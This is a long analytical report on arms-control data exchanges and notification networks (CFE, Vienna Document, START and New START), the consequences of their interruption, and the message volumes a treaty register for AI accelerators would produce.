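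Germany had to report a brigade with tanks in its CFE exchange, which went to 29 states, and in its Vienna Document exchange, which went to every OSCE state. Both exchanges had the same December deadline. Sweden reported its brigades only in the Vienna Document exchange because it was not a party to the CFE Treaty. The United States also used the CFE definitions of tanks and other equipment in its Vienna Document reports, so its entries for the same unit should have matched.

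Each agreement's governing body approves requirements that the network must meet, so the Forum must coordinate technical changes with the CFE and Open Skies commissions. A new CFE format could require changes to software that Sweden also uses. But the network did not depend on any one treaty. Dunay (2017) recounts in *Arms Control Arrangements under the Aegis of the OSCE* that Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007 and that NATO members later stopped sharing their CFE data with Russia. The Vienna Document states could still use the network.

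### Unequal equipment and missing reports

The United States prepared its Vienna Document reports with the Arms Control Enterprise System, which it also used for New START. A small state might have one station and a few trained officials, so its report could be late if one of them is ill in December. The OSCE now offers online courses on the exchanges, including modules in English and Russian. By its count, 915 people from 51 states have taken its courses on arms control and related subjects.

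Late reports are also harder to track when there are many senders. Washington only had to check whether Moscow had sent its data, while a Vienna Document state has to check 56 reports and may need to send several reminders. The Conflict Prevention Centre helps by giving the states monthly, quarterly and annual reports on how they are carrying out their commitments, according to the OSCE's *Confidence- and security-building*. It produces these with the Information Management and Reporting System (iMARS), a database on the network.

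Sending some messages to only some states also makes it harder to notice a lost message. Under New START, a gap in the running numbers showed that a message was missing. Suppose a state numbers all its messages in one series, sends 41 and 43 to everyone, and sends 42 only to its neighbours. A more distant state sees a gap even though it has missed nothing. The sender would need a separate series for each recipient or a list of the messages each recipient should have.

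A state can also withhold its data from one country and send them to the rest. In a large group this may be mainly symbolic, because the excluded country may still get the data from a friendly government that received them. It could also look up the figures in a shared database, unless the database has the same restrictions.

Having many participants has some advantages. When two states use the same armoured vehicle, the second to introduce it in Europe does not necessarily have to supply a full set of technical data. The United States can instead certify that the data another state has already provided are correct for its own version. More governments can also compare a notification with their own observations. Before the Zapad exercise of 2017, Russia reported fewer than 13,000 soldiers, below the level at which it would have had to admit observers. Dunay writes that the figure seemed deliberately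 reduced. The network could send the figure to every capital, but governments had to find out for themselves whether it was true.

### How much traffic there is

The OSCE does not appear to publish yearly message counts. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2026) states that the exchange of military information "remained at a high rate" but gives no number.

The rules allow a rough estimate of the annual exchanges. If every state sent each exchange as a single message to all the others in the same agreement, the deliveries in mid-December would be:

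Vienna Document: 57 × 56 = 3,192

CFE Treaty: 30 × 29 = 870

That is 4,062 deliveries, nearly twice the number of notifications the United States and Russia exchanged in an average year of New START. The states would have sent only 87 messages to produce them. The estimate leaves out the notifications states sent during the year, and it is too high when some states do not take part.

Tracking CFE equipment as closely as New START tracked missiles would have required about 205,000 notifications a year, which would have meant about 5.9 million deliveries. A server could easily have copied the messages, but 30 treaty offices, some of them very small, would have had to deal with them.

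### The network in 2025 and 2026

The network was still working in 2026. In an article about its security conference that June, the OSCE described the network as the secure channel between governments that supports the Vienna Document.

The network had kept running through a long budget dispute. After 2021, the OSCE had no agreed budget until 19 March 2026, when its members approved one of €123 million, 10.9 percent less than in 2021, according to the Italian Delegation to the OSCE. The secretariat's share fell by 9.1 percent, but that figure excludes computer services, so it does not show whether the network's funding was cut.

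The Conflict Prevention Centre also improved its software so that, from early 2025, it could update its databases in real time. Users receive the information sooner after a state sends it, but states do not have to report any earlier.

The Forum that manages the network worked less well than the network itself. According to the OSCE's annual report, one unnamed state regularly blocked the Forum's meetings in 2024, even those with only routine items on the agenda. A single state can also block changes to the network's rules, because they require consensus, but the daily running of the network requires no new decisions.

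The states were also sharing less information. The annual report records that in 2024 some states exchanged no military data and others did not send theirs to every state. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia withheld its data for 2023, citing Ukraine's refusal to take part in that year's exchange and a Czech decision to stop implementing the Vienna Document toward Russia.

It is unclear whether Russia still uses the network. The OSCE does not name the few capitals that have no station. A Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article written after Russia suspended verification visits in January 2022 states that all participating countries use the network to receive notifications, but that could include countries whose messages come through the Conflict Prevention Centre.

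Russia is probably still connected to the network. It remains a member of the OSCE and joined the unanimous approval of the 2026 budget. The network also carries cyber security messages unrelated to tanks or troops. Even if Russia sends no military data, it has good reason to stay connected to read what other states send. But this evidence is indirect, and none of it shows that Russia sent a message over the network in 2025 or 2026.

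## What was lost when the exchanges stopped

Between 2007 and 2026, Russia and the Western states lost some or all of their data exchanges four times. Each time, officials had to work without information they were used to having, and several have since described what they missed.

| Interruption | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's halt to CFE reporting, from 12 December 2007 | Russia's annual data and notifications, and inspections in Russia; from November 2011, American data for Russia | Exchanges among the other 29 parties; Russia's reports under the Vienna Document |
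| Gap between START I and New START, 5 December 2009 to 5 February 2011 | Notifications, six-monthly databases, inspections and monitoring at Votkinsk | Launch notices |
| Suspension of New START, from 28 February 2023 | Russia's data and notifications; American data from March and notifications from June | Launch notices; Russia's promise to keep to the limits |
| Expiry of New START, 5 February 2026 | Binding limits, protection for satellites, the treaty's commission | Launch notices; a conditional Russian promise on the limits |

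### CFE data without Russia

Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty three days before the annual exchange of December 2007. NATO members kept sending Russia their own data for almost four years, presumably hoping Russia would return. The United States stopped sending its data on 22 November 2011, about three weeks before that year's exchange, and its allies did the same. Russia's formal withdrawal on 7 November 2023 changed little in practice, because its last full set of figures was nearly 17 years old.

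The worst loss was probably on the flanks, where Russia's extra six-monthly reports also ended. Eight months after the halt, in August 2008, Russian troops fought a war in Georgia. Up-to-date reports would have given other governments a better count of Russian equipment in the Caucasus but little warning, since a regiment could drive to the border without Russia having to notify anyone.

The same is true of the Russian build-up around Ukraine in 2021 and early 2022. Western governments followed it for months with satellites and other intelligence, and an annual exchange probably would not have warned them sooner. But with an exchange they would have known how many tanks a regiment owned, which would have helped them judge how much of it had left its barracks.

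Russia began to reorganise its army in 2008 and replaced most of its divisions with brigades, so after a few years the data from the old exchanges was out of date. The Vienna Document filled part of the gap until Russia withheld its figures for 2023.

### Fourteen months between two treaties

START I expired while negotiators were still working on New START. The last START database was for July 2009 and the first New START exchange came in March 2011, so each side went about 20 months without a full inventory of the other's forces.

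American officials could no longer count the missiles that left Votkinsk. Russia was adding fewer than ten missiles a year at the time, so the number that left during the gap was probably no more than:

10 × 14 ÷ 12 = about 12

The New START record of those missiles came from Russia's own declaration, without a monitor at the gate or a 48-hour notice. A state that wanted a small hidden reserve could have built one in those months, although it would still have had to hide the extra missiles from inspectors after April 2011.

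Michael Elliott represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?*, he recalls that the earlier agreements had been "giving confidence to the intelligence community". The gap between START and New START was not a hard test of that confidence, because each side had 15 years of recent records on the other and both expected a new treaty soon.

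### The suspension of New START

Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, he said Russia would not resume participation unless the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks. The *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* describes what followed.

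| Date in 2023 | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 February | Russia formally notifies the United States of the suspension and stops sending notifications |
| 1 March | Cut-off date for the six-monthly data; Russia sends no update, and the United States withholds its own |
| 14 March | The United States tells Russia that the suspension is legally invalid and that the treaty still binds it |
| March | The United States proposes an emergency session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission; Russia refuses |
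| 1 June | The United States begins to withhold its notifications |

The United States called its own steps lawful countermeasures. When one state breaks an obligation to another, international law allows the other to withhold what it owes in return, to get the first to comply again. This may be why the United States insisted that the treaty was still in force. It also kept sending notifications for three months while receiving none. At its earlier average of 1,060 a year, that would have been about 270 notifications.

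At the same rate, the two sides withheld roughly this many before the treaty expired:

Russia: 1,060 × 2.94 years = about 3,100

United States: 1,060 × 2.68 years = about 2,800

The United States and Russia also each withheld six of the databases due every six months. After that, nobody could update the September 2022 record, so any new exchange would have to start with a fresh inventory.

The two sides also stopped exchanging telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight. New START had provided for each side to share data on up to five of its launches a year, but Russia refused to meet to choose them.

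The *Report to Congress* for 2024 had to list each side's reductions. It lists six American Minuteman III missiles and eight first stages of Trident II missiles, with the method used for each. The State Department wrote that it could give neither totals nor reductions for Russia.

### Was Russia within the warhead limit?

The State Department reported to Congress each year on whether Russia was keeping to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads.

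| Year covered | Finding |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Could not determine whether Russia stayed within the limit all year; thought it was probably under the limit at the end |
| 2023 | Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the limits |
| 2024 | Could not determine whether Russia stayed within the limit all year; "high confidence" that there was no large-scale activity above the limits; Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times |

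The entry for 2023 follows the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, which notes that successive reports after the suspension reached this conclusion.

The finding for 2024 combines confidence about large changes with doubt about small ones, and there is a good reason for this. To add several hundred warheads, Russia would have to open missiles at several bases, and satellites would have many chances to notice the work. A small excess could come from one submarine. Suppose Russia has 1,500 deployed warheads and a submarine returns from long maintenance. Its crew loads 16 missiles with four warheads each:

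1,500 + (16 × 4) = 1,564

Russia is now 14 over the limit until it unloads something else. Poor scheduling could cause this without any plan to cheat. While the notifications lasted, the United States would have learned within five days that the 16 missiles were back in their tubes, and it could then have compared its estimate with Russia's next declaration. By 2024 it was receiving neither notifications nor declarations. Russia's last declared total, 1,549 in September 2022, had left almost no margin.

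State Department officials acknowledged that data, notifications and inspections would not have removed all uncertainty about the number of warheads in 2024. They also judged that Russia's violations did not threaten American national security. These statements are fair evidence that the United States could manage without the data for two years, but weaker evidence that it could manage for ten, because its analysts in 2024 could still draw on what they had learned from earlier inspections and notifications.

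### Estimates from outside government

Independent analysts lost access to the declared total of deployed warheads. The Federation of American Scientists has since published estimates of how many warheads each side could deploy if it loaded its existing missiles and bombers to capacity.

| Weapons | Possible American increase in warheads | Possible Russian increase | How quickly the United States could do it |
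|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | Up to 400 | About 400 | Slowly, with much labour and money |
| Submarine missiles | Realistically 400 to 500; at most 800 to 900 | 200 to 300 | Over many months, as each boat returns to port |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Within days or weeks |

If Russia used all the spare room on its missiles, the last declared total would grow to between:

1,549 + 400 + 200 = 2,149

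and 1,549 + 400 + 300 = 2,249

The upper figure is 45 percent above the last declaration, with no change to the bombers. These are estimates of capacity, and the federation thinks a maximum increase is highly unlikely. But outsiders could once quote a single declared number, and now they have to judge where in that range Russia probably is.

At least one gap in the data predated the suspension. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, so even a complete exchange would not have shown a state moving hundreds of weapons from storage onto its aircraft, the fastest way to put more warheads into service.

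### What the expiry changed

The notifications had already stopped by the time New START ended on 5 February 2026, so the effects of its ending were mainly legal. Until then, the United States could formally accuse Russia of a violation each time it failed to send its data. Since then, withholding data has not been a violation.

New START also barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and other technical means of verification, some of which give early warning of an attack. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that if an early-warning satellite stops working, analysts could now suspect that an attack has begun. A promise not to interfere would not stop a state preparing to strike, but it gives both sides a reason to leave the satellites alone in ordinary times.

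The Bilateral Consultative Commission also ended. It had not met since 2021, so the practical loss in 2026 was small, but the two sides no longer have an agreed place to ask about a strange observation.

### Four uses of the data

Officials most often discuss using the data to count weapons. The State Department explains in the *Report to Congress* that the six-monthly declarations gave it a baseline for estimating deployed warheads. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told the Council on Foreign Relations that both countries had grown used to having their deployments "laid bare to the other side".

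Knowing the ordinary pattern of work at a base also helps an analyst notice something unusual. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official who worked on strategic stability, says inspections helped American intelligence understand the structure of Russia's forces, and Russia learned about American forces the same way. If a satellite showed work at six silos in one week, the United States would soon learn from notifications which missiles had come out and perhaps why. Without notifications, analysts might not be able to tell from the pictures whether the work was routine maintenance or the start of an effort to add warheads.

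For satellite operators, the most useful message was probably the 48-hour notice before a solid-fuel missile left its plant. If a plant ships ten missiles a year on separate days, the notices mark out:

10 × 2 days = 20 days

The operators can concentrate on those 20 days. Without notices, they have to watch all year or accept missing some departures. Officials have said less in public about this use, presumably because the details would show what the satellites can do. But the State Department says the treaty's measures provided information that national technical means could not on their own.

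The former officials sound most worried about planning. Elliott expects intelligence estimates to widen from narrow figures into "a range of possibilities". Military commanders would then become more cautious and "probably ask for more stuff", which costs money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative similarly argues that losing both the data and the commission could lead to worst-case planning. According to the Federation of American Scientists, both countries designed their new missiles, submarines and bombers assuming that neither would exceed New START's limits. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the cost of the American programmes at about $1 trillion over the next decade.

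An American planner who wants enough weapons to cover every Russian launcher can plan for 500 if she knows there are 500. If the estimate is 450 to 650, she has to either plan for 650 or risk having too few weapons, and few planners are rewarded for taking that risk. Her Russian counterpart then sees an American force built for 650 and makes the same choice. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, objects to a larger American force on the grounds that Russia and China would increase theirs too, and the United States would be "back with the same problem".

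Still, most of this is prediction. Americans who want more deployed warheads mainly point to China, and better data from Russia would not have answered two of the arguments for a larger force. Long himself supports a modest increase because China's growing force gives the United States more targets to cover. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, then the senior arms control official at the National Security Council, said that growth in other countries' arsenals might require a larger American force.

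In July 2025, before New START expired, Congress provided $62 million to reopen the four missile tubes that the United States had converted on each submarine to meet the treaty's limits, with work to begin after 1 March 2026. Russia had complained for years that it could not confirm that the conversions were permanent. They can be reversed, although the Federation of American Scientists expects this to take several months or even years. Russia's worry now looks better founded than it did in 2019, even if the United States had followed the treaty's text.

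Expertise was also lost. Elliott says that experienced officials used to train the next generation and that this "train has been broken now". He thinks it can be rebuilt, but the Federation of American Scientists says that cuts at the State Department and two other agencies that work on nuclear arms and intelligence will make that harder.

### The critics

Some American officials think the United States lost little. Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control and nonproliferation, sorts the nuclear weapons of the United States, Russia and China into six blocks, one long-range and one shorter-range for each country. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (2026) quotes him as saying that New START covered "only two blocks out of six". His superior, Thomas DiNanno, called Russia's lead in shorter-range nuclear weapons an "intolerable disadvantage", according to Liang. Secretary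 of State Marco Rubio says China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and now has more than 600, as Radio Tavisupleba, a Georgian-language broadcaster, reports. The treaty also did not cover Russia's new cruise missile or underwater drone.

The treaty's defenders mostly accept that these gaps mattered. Gottemoeller says that limits on shorter-range warheads should be the top American priority in any new talks. The defenders disagree with the critics about what to do in the meantime. A count of two blocks is still accurate for those two, and losing it reveals nothing about the other four. The critics' argument is therefore a poor reason to give up the data that existed, though it is a good reason to seek a wider agreement.

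Another objection is that satellites do most of the monitoring. The American finding for 2024, which suggested that Russia might briefly have exceeded the warhead limit, gives this some support. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the finding rested on national technical means. Outsiders cannot confirm this because the details are in a classified annex, but no American had inspected a Russian base since 2020, and the notifications had stopped.

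The federation also describes a proposal for "Cooperative Technical Means", under which states would use government or commercial satellites to monitor each other's forces without inspectors. The satellites could count silos and mobile launchers and follow bombers from base to base, but the proposal does not list warheads among the things they could track. Satellites may therefore be enough to verify a limit on launchers, but a limit on warheads needs declarations and someone to check them.

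The hardest objection to answer is that a state can stop reporting whenever it likes, as Russia did in 2007 and again in 2023. In a 2026 letter to Rubio, Brian Mast and Keith Self, two Republican leaders on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote that Russia had repeatedly violated New START while the treaty constrained the United States. Rubio makes the simpler point that a treaty needs at least two parties.

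Vaynman argues that a formal agreement makes a violation matter because everyone understands that the state has broken its word. In 2023 the United States also knew at once, because Russia's messages stopped on a particular day. American officials could respond within weeks, whereas they might never have found a hidden missile. The United States also still had its twelve years of records from before the halt.

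These replies are sound but limited. An exchange gives a state early notice that its rival has stopped cooperating, but it cannot make the rival continue. The penalty was also mild both times. Russia lost only its access to data about American and NATO forces, and after 2007 that took almost four years. The critics are right that the exchanges were least dependable when relations were worst, which is when the data would have been most useful.

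According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, some members of Congress see continued value in nuclear arms control agreements with Russia and want both sides to observe New START's limits, while others point to Russia's violations.

### Talks in 2026

Putin offered in September 2025 to observe New START's central limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The offer did not include verification. Trump said it sounded like a good idea but never formally accepted it. On the day the treaty expired, he called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead.

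That week, Russian and American negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal arrangement to keep the limits for at least six months. Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, confirmed they had talked about arms control but said any extension would have to be formal, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. On 17 February Yeaw said he knew of no "gentleman's agreement" to observe the limits. Russia had promised restraint if the United States did the same, and the United States said it was free to do as it chose.

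The two governments disagreed about who should take part in talks and what they should discuss. The Trump administration wanted to include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), although Trump had said in January that he would make a deal with Russia alone. China refused to join, arguing that Russia and the United States should first cut their much larger arsenals. Russia wanted relations to improve more broadly before it would discuss nuclear weapons.

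In June, Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, mentioned certain American signals that the two countries might discuss strategic stability, but said that no such dialogue existed, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026). Kommersant (2026) found no dialogue under way in August, six months after New START expired. In October, Ryabkov told RIA Novosti (2026) that he saw no basis for resuming arms control talks with the United States.

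On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration repeating that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date and announced no negotiations on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration did not set ambitious goals. The next day Ryabkov told Interfax that it might become a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect formal bilateral or trilateral talks soon.

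The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests starting with a three-way agreement on launch notices and a Chinese risk reduction center to handle them. Later, each country could promise to deploy no more than 700 missiles and bombers, a limit China would be unlikely to reach even with every launcher loaded. The council warns that these promises could become unstable without formal verification.

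Trump went further in Shenzhen and did not rule out mutual inspections of the three arsenals under a future agreement, according to Vedomosti (2026). But inspectors would need declared inventories to check. Russia and the United States last exchanged theirs in September 2022, and China has never joined a treaty that limits its long-range nuclear weapons and requires it to declare them.

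## What a notification system for AI accelerators would record, and how many messages it would send

No treaty requires states to declare their AI accelerators, but researchers have been designing registers for them since at least 2023. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and six would track chip production. The six-layer verification scheme that Baker and colleagues proposed in 2025 includes both.

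### The proposals

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes an early design. It was meant to let governments check each other's promises about large training runs, which requires knowing who owns the chips. The record would start at the factories, because only a few can make leading chips. Each company that handled a chip would be responsible for it until the next one took over, and a "chip owner directory" would list the final owner's name beside the chip's ID. The owner would then report any resale or damage, and investigators could look into any claim that a large number of chips had been lost.

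*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes a ledger of transfers, which auditors could use to find the company responsible when chips went astray. It treats how to mark each chip cost-effectively as an open question. Shavit points out that chips often already have a burned-in serial number, so the hard part is probably making that number impossible to copy or change.

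Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a register as highly feasible in under a year. The register would also list data centers that have no AI chips yet but could take them later, much as START I's site diagrams showed empty structures built to hold missiles. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would also track each leading chip from the factory to its destruction, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would add the owner's stated purpose for the chip.

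The strictest plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI much more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would keep nearly all AI chips in monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together. Sixteen of these Nvidia chips, which went on sale in 2022, cost about $500,000 in 2025.

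| Proposal | What the register would hold | Who would report or keep it | When it would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | ID and owner of each data-center chip | Each holder in turn, then the owner | On delivery, resale or damage |
| *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | Stock and flow of new leading chips | Producers, sellers and resellers | At each transfer |
| Scher and Thiergart | Owner and location of each chip; a separate list of data centers | Owners and data-center operators | At each sale |
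| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | ID, ownership and transfers up to destruction | Producers, sellers and resellers | At each transfer |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Serial number, ownership history, location, declared use | Possibly a new international body | From manufacture, then at each transfer |
| Scher and colleagues | A register of chips with chain-of-custody records | The states in the agreement | First within 120 days; 14 days' notice of a transfer |

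Most of these designs depend on transfers between companies. START I and New START dealt mainly with moves that didn't change ownership, since each state owned all its missiles. A chip register for a treaty would need messages about both changes of ownership and changes of location, because a company can ship 10,000 chips from one of its data centers to another without selling any.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes a different approach, in which chips contain secure tracking hardware. Each chip might report its location at set times, whether or not it had moved. At one report a day, 10 million chips would send 3.65 billion reports a year, nearly all of them showing no change. Treaty notifications require far fewer messages because a state sends one only when something happens.

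### A message about ten racks

Suppose a cloud company takes delivery of ten racks, each with 72 Nvidia B300 chips, at a data center that already has 100,000 accelerators. A message modelled on New START's Format 3 might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Compared with a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Sender, year and running number | The same, with more digits |
| Type | B300 | The same |
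| Location of the change | Name and coordinates of the data center | The same, without a silo number |
| Serial numbers | 720, grouped by rack | Usually one or a few |
| Previous and new owner | The server maker; the cloud company | No such field |
| Change, and total afterwards | +720; 100,720 | The same |
| Date of change | Day the racks arrived | The same |
| Remarks | New equipment | The same |

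Most of the notification form can stay nearly the same. It needs a new field for the chips' owner, and a treaty that limited training might also require one for their user.

The parties would also have to agree on what counts as one chip. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million GPUs of its Blackwell generation. Each Blackwell package contains two pieces of silicon, and he was counting the pieces. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates chip sales from company accounts and other reports, therefore reads his figure as 3 million packages. If one state counted pieces and another counted packages, the first would declare twice as many chips for the same hardware, even if both reported honestly.

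Counting packages would still treat chips of very different power as equal. Analysts often convert chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed at a common kind of arithmetic with an H100's. By Epoch's figures, an H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, counts as about 0.15 of an H100, and a B200 counts as about 2.5. Under the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, a company could therefore keep 106 H20s or six B200s in an unmonitored building.

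A treaty could give each type of chip an agreed performance value, as START I attributed a number of warheads to each type of missile. Anyone could then estimate total computing capacity by multiplying each value by the number of chips of that type. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, real performance can differ from the published specifications. But a fixed value would be much easier to check than the work each chip actually did, and the inaccuracy seems tolerable if both sides use the same table.

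### How many accelerators there are

By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia accounted for about half of them. Epoch's quarterly estimates add up to about 8.5 million chips in 2024 and 7.7 million in the first nine months of 2025, a pace of just over 10 million a year. The table shows the last full quarter in that data.

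| Designer | Chips shipped, July to September 2025 | In H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,032,000 | 2,373,000 |
| Google | 781,000 | 796,000 |
| Amazon | 575,000 | 388,000 |
| Huawei | 200,000 | 132,000 |
| AMD | 114,000 | 203,000 |
| Total | 2,702,000 | 3,892,000 |

If the makers had only kept up that quarter's pace, the total would have reached about 30 million by the autumn of 2026. The true figure may be higher. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 110 percent in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Suppose 80 percent of that paid for computing hardware, at the $43,000 that Epoch assumes for a B300:

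$107.6 billion × 0.8 ÷ $43,000 = about 2 million chips

That is twice Nvidia's figure in the table. Newer chips probably cost more, so the real number was probably somewhat lower.

These are all estimates of deliveries. Epoch does not subtract retired chips, and some delivered chips are not yet installed. Most of Epoch's ranges span a factor of about two, and Amazon's figures are the least certain. Even for Nvidia, Epoch's model gives about 2.5 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, 15 percent fewer than the company's own figure. A treaty's first data exchange would have to replace these estimates with declarations, including for chips sold years earlier whose location the maker may not know.

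Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. They attribute 1.12 million of the rest to China, but Epoch's sales data list 1.25 million chips from Huawei alone by the end of 2025, so they are probably counting H100-equivalents rather than individual chips. Either way, more than a fifth of the world's AI computing power had no named owner in this data, although some of it belongs to smaller companies that analysts know about.

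Google and Amazon shipped half the chips in the table, and Google uses most of its own in its own data centers. Such a chip might never change owners after its first delivery, so a register updated only when a chip is sold could miss most of what happens to the chip.

### Thirteen million messages

New START produced about 1.3 notifications a year for each launcher or bomber the treaty allowed. For 10 million chips, the same rate gives:

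10,000,000 × 1.3 = 13 million messages a year

13,000,000 ÷ 365 = about 36,000 a day, or 25 a minute

A notification system covering 30 million chips would send 39 million messages a year, or 107,000 a day. The United States and Russia together exchanged about six a day.

Missiles are an imperfect guide, because a missile returns to the workshop every so often for decades, whereas an accelerator makes most of its journeys when it is new. A new chip might leave the packaging plant, arrive at a server maker, leave again and arrive at a data center. With 10 million new chips a year, that is:

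10,000,000 × 4 = 40 million messages a year

The chip might then stay where it is until it breaks or its owner replaces it. Most messages would therefore be about newly made chips, and their number would depend more on how many chips the factories made than on how many already existed.

New START's own forms could not have handled this without changes. The numbering rules that the U.S. Department of Defense publishes allowed each side 9,999 messages a year, with up to 999 items in each:

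9,999 × 999 = 9,989,001 item changes per party per year

That is nearly 10 million, but only if every message is full, and few messages would report exactly 999 chips of one type from one place on one day. The ceiling is also not firm, since some of the forms have room for more, and a programmer could raise it by adding a few digits.

The volume of data wouldn't be a problem either. If each message were 1,000 characters long, the 13 million messages sent in a year would take up about 13 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

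### Drug packages

Companies already track far larger numbers of small objects. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists pharmaceutical supply chains among its precedents for chip tracking. In the United States, the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires manufacturers to put a serial number on each package of most prescription drugs. The country has about 340 million people. If they used only one package each per year, and each package passed from the manufacturer to a wholesaler and then to a pharmacy, the companies would have to record:

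340,000,000 × 2 = 680 million transfers a year

That is 52 times the 13 million chip messages, and real drug use is certainly higher. An accelerator also costs tens of thousands of dollars, so adding a few cents to record each move would hardly change its price.

The comparison shows that message volume is not the main obstacle, but not that a treaty register would work equally well. A drug package travels a short way in one direction, and its record can end at the pharmacy. Companies pass their records along the supply chain without sending every one to a central government database, and the same regulator oversees them all. A chip treaty would need records that a rival government could rely on for years.

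The messages would also be harder for people to handle than for computers. Under New START, a notification about one American missile went through several offices. Reviewing each of 13 million chip messages for ten minutes would take about 2.2 million hours, or a year of full-time work for 1,200 people. Software would have to accept routine messages and refer only the unusual ones to staff.

Even then, if one percent of messages contained a mistake, the parties would have 130,000 errors a year, or about 356 a day. At the same error rate, New START would have had about 21 a year, few enough for officials to discuss individually. With hundreds a day, a company that deliberately falsified a report could hope it would pass for another clerical mistake. The parties would need to rank discrepancies, perhaps by the number of H100-equivalents involved and how long each discrepancy had lasted.

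Deadlines would matter too. Suppose 10 million chips ship in a year, each journey takes 14 days, and the recipient has five days to report the arrival. If nobody reports departures separately, the register has the wrong location for:

10,000,000 × (14 + 5) ÷ 365 = about 520,000 chips on an average day

Epoch estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. A register would therefore need to limit transit time, like the 30-day limit in START.

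### Chip, rack or site

The parties could cut the traffic by reporting larger units. Here is the same stock of 10 million chips at the New START rate:

| Unit | Number of units | Messages a year | Messages a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 10,000,000 | 13 million | 36,000 |
| A rack of 72 chips | About 139,000 | About 181,000 | 495 |
| A site with 1,000 chips | 10,000 | 13,000 | 36 |
| A site with 100,000 chips | 100 | 130 | One every three days |

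Reporting by site would produce the least work. It would also suit a data-center register like the one Scher and Thiergart describe, which could cover sites with at least about one megawatt of power, or roughly 1,000 H100s. They think thousands to tens of thousands of data centers would meet that threshold. But a message that gave only a site's total number of chips would not show that an owner had replaced 100,000 H100s with 100,000 B200s, which would raise the site's computing power about two and a half times.

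The rack is a convenient unit for notifications. Most of Nvidia's Blackwell chips come in racks of 72. A rack costs around $3 million and is much harder to take out of a building unnoticed than a single chip. Racks are less suitable as the basic entry in a register, because replacing a faulty part can leave a rack with different chips from the ones its owner declared. Older chips often came in servers of eight, and other designers group their chips differently.

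The register and the messages can use different units. The register could list every chip by serial number, while each message covered a whole rack or delivery and listed the serial numbers in it, as in the example of the ten racks. New START worked this way when one message covered several missiles. At 72 chips per message, the two sides would exchange about 495 messages a day and still know where each chip was. A chip would need its own message only when it moved alone, for example to a repair shop.

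### A 10 percent threshold

The CFE Treaty limited the number of messages by requiring a separate one only when a unit's holdings in a category changed by at least 10 percent. Under the same rule, the owner of a site with 100,000 chips could remove 9,999 without reporting it until the next full exchange. Those chips would be worth about $250 million at $25,000 each, roughly what Nvidia earned per H100-class chip.

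To see what those chips could do, suppose they are all H100s running at half their peak speed. Shavit puts the peak at 10^15 operations a second. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations, so the time needed to reach its limit is:

days = 10^24 ÷ (chips × 10^15 × 0.5 × 86,400)

| Chips at the site | Smallest change that needs a message | Largest change that does not | Time for the unreported chips to reach the limit |
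|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 99 | 234 days |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 999 | 23 days |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 9,999 | 2.3 days |

A percentage threshold therefore lets the largest sites move the most chips without notification, and those chips could do the most computing. This was tolerable for tanks, because an army that gathered the missing tanks in a few units would have had to report the increase in those units. Chips from several sites could go straight to an undeclared building, where no reported total would rise. If 100 sites with 100,000 chips each lost 9,999, just under the threshold, 999,900 chips could disappear between two exchanges without any notification.

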